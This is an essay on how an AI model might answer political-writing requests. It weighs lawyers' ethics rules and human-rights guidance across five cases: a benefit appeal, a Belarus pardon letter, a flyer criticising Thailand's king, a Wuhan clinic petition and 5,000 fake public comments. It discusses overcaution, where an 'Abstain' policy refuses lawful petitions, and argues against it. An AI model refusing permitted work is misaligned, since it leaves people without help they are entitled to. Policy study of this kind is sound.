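Lawyers have long had to help people whose aims they dislike. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), a lawyer pursues the client's lawful objectives and does not endorse the client's views by doing so. According to the official comments, nobody should go without a lawyer because their cause is unpopular. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2* also lets the client set the objectives.

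A lawyer may offer limited help if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A short phone call can be enough for a simple problem, but not if it is too short to produce advice the client can rely on. Whether the person can rely on the help is also a useful test for "inform only".

The client's choice has limits. Under the Massachusetts rule, a lawyer can't help with what he knows is crime or fraud, though he can explain the consequences. American lawyers also can't knowingly make a false statement to a court, and they must mention a binding precedent against their client if the other side hasn't. But in an ordinary contested case, they don't have to volunteer every unhelpful fact.

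An assistant differs from a lawyer in that it can't check who the user is and a court may later read the conversation. These are reasons to ask more questions, especially about other people, but poor reasons to refuse someone help with her own letter.

Those who help human-rights defenders give more weight to the people named in a text. *Engaging with UN Special Procedures* (2026), a guide from the International Service for Human Rights, explains that anyone sending an appeal to the UN's independent experts needs the consent of the victim, a relative or a legal representative. Whoever consents must understand that the government will receive a letter naming the victim, and that the UN will later publish the letter.

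In *Reprisals Handbook*, Sinclair (2025) leaves the choice of route to the defender, after a risk assessment. The handbook also shows why the assessment has to consider risks to people other than the one asking. The UN Secretary-General's reports for 2010 to 2023 name the victim in 588 cases of intimidation or reprisal against people who dealt with the UN. In 14% of those cases, relatives or acquaintances suffered too. These figures count only known reprisals, so they can't show how likely a reprisal is.

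Both traditions come closest to "write and warn". They also add a duty, absent from policy, to people who appear in the text but never spoke to the assistant.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Write on request | Write and warn | Inform only | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit appeal in Leeds | Letter | Letter, and any risk to an existing award | Deadline and form | Letter, since the matter is personal |
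| Pardon letter for a jailed son in Belarus | Whatever his mother asks for | Letter, after asking what he wants | Procedure and contacts | Depends on whether mercy counts as politics |
| Flyer about Thailand's king, for Brisbane | Flyer | Flyer, and the risk of travelling to Thailand | Summary of the law and the debate | Refusal |
| Signature drive in Wuhan | Letter and list | Letter, and a list that tells signers where it will go | Rules on petitioning | Refusal |
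| 5,000 comments under different names | Refusal if the law forbids it | Refusal, and an honest alternative | How to comment | Refusal |

### The benefit appeal

"Inform only" is the only approach that leaves the woman in Leeds without a letter. It fails the lawyers' test because she can't rely on a general page that would leave out her two points for dressing. The assistant should ask about dates and daily activities, then draft her letter.

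Her neighbour with the partial award should get the warning before the draft, because people tend to send a letter once they have one.

Suppose the woman asks the assistant to cut the sentence about her two better days. The cut misleads nobody, because the official can still infer those days from "about five days a week", but the sentence makes the letter more convincing. If she wants "five days" changed to "every day", the assistant should decline that change, explain why and keep the rest of the draft. Knowingly making a false statement to get a benefit is a crime.

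### The pardon letter

A mother in Belarus wants a pardon letter for her son, who is in prison over a protest. He is the petitioner, so he should decide the letter's aims. An assistant that simply writes on request could give her a confession in his name that he has already refused to sign. It should first ask her whether he wants to petition at all.

If she can't reach him, it could offer a letter in her own name, provided the rules let relatives ask:

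> I am the mother of [name], who is in [prison]. He has served [time] of his sentence and has [illness]. I ask you to release him. I am writing for myself, and nothing here is a statement by my son.

This admits no crime, but it still treats the president as entitled to free him. She should know that before she sends it, because some prisoners refuse to treat the president that way.

A family can also petition the UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention. According to ISHR, they can do so without going through the country's courts first, and the group's opinions are not binding but have led to the release of many detainees. A submission should set out facts and dates in order and avoid emotional language, so it is very different from a plea for mercy. The two could also conflict, because the government will see both, and a letter full of remorse is hard to reconcile with a claim that the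 detention is arbitrary. In 41 of the cases Sinclair counts, reprisals came after the UN had raised the victim's case in public.

A group that knows the prison may well help her more than a draft would, but referring her to one can carry risk. Belarus has declared the rights group Viasna an extremist formation, so a mother who contacts it from her own phone could endanger herself. An assistant limited to "inform only" therefore needs to give warnings too.

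### The flyer about Thailand's king

The group in Brisbane wants a flyer criticising the king. Respect for local law favours helping them, because Australian law allows the flyer. The assistant could draft this:

> In 2018 King Vajiralongkorn took the Crown's fortune into his own name. Thais who criticise him can get 15 years in prison. Join us in King George Square on Saturday at 2 p.m.

The assistant should ask whose names will appear and whether any of those people travel to Thailand or have family there. Thai courts can try people for insulting the king even if they did so abroad. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, translated parts of a banned biography of the previous king while living in Colorado. Police arrested him on a visit to Thailand in 2011, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He later received a royal pardon.

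This danger justifies a warning but not a refusal. The human-rights federation FIDH concludes in *The unsayable Q&A on Thailand’s lèse-majesté* that enforcing the law violates fundamental rights, including the right to liberty. A developer that refuses to help the Brisbane group applies that law where no Thai court could make it do so. The assistant should still decline to write invented stories about the king's private life or any call for violence. The Oversight Board's decisions about Meta similarly protect sharp political criticism but not incitement.

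If the same request came from Bangkok, "write on request" would not settle the case, because it covers only lawful texts. Under "write and warn", a developer could reasonably decide either way. The user may understand and accept the danger, but the flyer could also endanger the people who print it and hand it out. If the assistant refuses, it should say openly that the danger is the reason, so that the user can weigh it herself.

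### The signature drive in Wuhan

A woman in Wuhan wants 300 neighbours to sign a letter asking the district to keep a clinic open. The daughter in Leeds is asking for almost the same thing, and both are acting lawfully. But they face different risks, and in Wuhan the neighbours share the risk.

The assistant should ask whether anyone has tried a private letter, who will keep the list and whether the neighbours know where it is going. It should tell her that organisers usually fare worse than signers and that no more than five people may deliver the petition. She might then prefer a letter from herself alone, or from five neighbours. If she still wants the list, the assistant should write the letter and put something like this at the top of the signature sheet:

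> This letter and every name on this sheet will go to the district government. You do not have to sign. You can cross out your name until Friday.

This borrows ISHR's consent rule for letters to the UN. It only partly answers the objection that 300 people would run a risk they never discussed with the assistant. Some will sign because the woman asking them is a neighbour standing in front of them. A blunter notice, for instance that signers could lose their jobs, might inform them better, but officials could read it as an accusation and punish her. She can explain the danger to the signers in person instead.

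"Abstain" protects the neighbours from the list but leaves them without a clinic petition. It may be the only safe policy for a Chinese developer, because the state holds the developer responsible for what its model writes. A developer outside China doesn't have that excuse for refusing a petition that Chinese law allows.

### The 5,000 comments

Here the assistant needs to ask whether 5,000 people exist and have each agreed to send the comment. If they haven't, it should refuse, whether or not a law forbids inventing commenters. Some places may have no such law, which is a gap in "write on request". The lawyers' ban on assisting fraud is a better guide, because the comments would mislead officials into thinking that 5,000 people hold a view when perhaps one does.

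If the user runs an anglers' association with 5,000 members who do agree, the assistant can write one detailed comment for all of them to sign. It can also prepare a few questions, such as which river a member fishes and what has changed there, so that members can write their own. It shouldn't reword one comment 5,000 times, even with every member's consent, because that would make one text look like 5,000 independent opinions.

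OpenAI's usage policies prohibit generating political messages at scale. An assistant that helps 5,000 anglers one at a time also produces political messages at scale, but that is fine because each message comes from a real person who supplied the reasons. A model can't always distinguish these anglers from someone faking comments, who can ask for one comment per conversation. The developer could look for repeated requests across an account, but it would then be monitoring honest petitioners too.

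### Changing the cause

Suppose a man in Wuhan wants signatures in favour of closing the clinic, because the district has promised a bigger one. The assistant should ask him the same questions, write him an equally good letter and put the same notice on the sheet. It should also ask whether people are free to refuse to sign, since an employer or a neighbourhood official may be collecting the signatures.

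A royalist in Brisbane who wants a flyer defending the king should also get one as forceful and accurate as the critics', but he doesn't need the warning about Thai prisons. Being even-handed means holding each side to the same standard, though the warnings can differ because the dangers differ. A developer can test this by swapping the cause, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how forceful and accurate the drafts are, as well as counting refusals. An assistant following "Abstain" would pass this test by refusing the men in both Wuhan and Brisbane, even though the district government and the palace have their own press offices.

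Petitions against a minority are harder, but most of "write and warn" still applies. Suppose a man in Leeds asks for a petition against planning permission for a mosque. If he is worried about parking, the assistant can ask what he has seen on his street and write that up. It should tell him that the council can't lawfully refuse permission because of the worshippers' religion, and it should decline to include invented crime figures or insults.

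Now suppose he wants Parliament to ban mosques. Asking Parliament to change the law is lawful, so an assistant following "write on request" would write it. OpenAI allows persuasion of a broad audience on any political topic but bars text that demeans people for their religion, so a politely worded version might be allowed. The lawyers' rules offer some support for both helping and refusing. Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court comments protect unpopular causes, but also let a lawyer and client agree to exclude methods the lawyer finds repugnant.

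The argument for helping the Brisbane group despite Thai law was that people have a right to criticise rulers, and the right to worship has the same standing. An assistant that relies on human rights in one case must also apply them in the next. It should therefore decline to write persuasive text for taking a basic right, such as worship or the vote, from people because of who they are. It can still explain how petitions to Parliament work and set out the arguments on both sides. Where rights conflict, as when an employer restricts religious dress, it should give both sides full help.

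This is the least certain of the answers here. The assistant would refuse some lawful petitions, people disagree about which rights are basic, and a company would be drawing the line for millions of users. Someone who finds that worse than helping with an ugly petition has good reason to prefer "write on request".

### When the operator forbids political help

The advice charity in Leeds might tell its chatbot to stay out of politics. If the daughter then asks for help with her campaign, the chatbot should say that it can't help with campaigns on this site and that another assistant might. A lawyer has the same duty to explain the limits when a client expects more help than the rules allow.

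OpenAI sets a similar standard. The model must not quietly follow an operator's instruction if that would mislead the user. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say that it can't use miles and answer in kilometres. Instructions the operator has marked as confidential are an exception, but even then the model should normally refuse to answer questions about them rather than lie.

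The assistant should still help with the mother's benefit appeal under the ban, because a claim for money she is owed isn't politics in the ordinary sense. The ban does rule out help with the flyer and the signature drive. Losing that help does little harm if the user learns of the limit and can go elsewhere, but in a country where the state approves every available assistant, there may be nowhere else to go. The assistant should refuse to produce the 5,000 false comments, whatever the cause and whatever the operator wants.

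### Challenging a rule and evading it

A petitioner asks an authority to change a rule or make an exception, while someone who evades a rule breaks it and hopes nobody notices. The lawyers' code distinguishes between the two. A lawyer may explain the consequences of breaking a law and help a client test in good faith whether the law is valid, even by disobeying it, but may not recommend ways to commit a crime and get away with it.

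China allows a group of petitioners to send at most five representatives. If the forty unpaid builders want to ask the petition office to admit them all, an assistant should write the request. If they plan instead to send eight groups of five during the morning, the assistant should warn them that an official could call this an organised disturbance, even though it follows the wording of the rule, and let them decide. It should decline to supply false names for them to give at the door.

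An assistant can help someone challenge a rule without deciding whether it is fair, since people may question fair rules too. Before helping someone evade a rule, it would have to judge the rule after hearing only one side, so it should be more cautious.

Refusing all such help also has a downside. Pattison and colleagues observe that people used to swap advice about bad rules on public forums, where others could find it. If they now ask an assistant in private and it declines, that shared record stops growing.

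The distinction between challenging a rule and breaking it is weakest where the state punishes the challenge itself. Suppose a woman in Bangkok wants to write to her member of parliament in favour of amending section 112. A court dissolved the Move Forward party for pursuing the same cause. She is challenging the rule openly, but a Thai prosecutor might still treat her letter as an offence. An assistant shouldn't treat her request as one for help in breaking the law. Because only her name is on the letter, the assistant should warn her of the legal risk and draft the letter if she still wants it.
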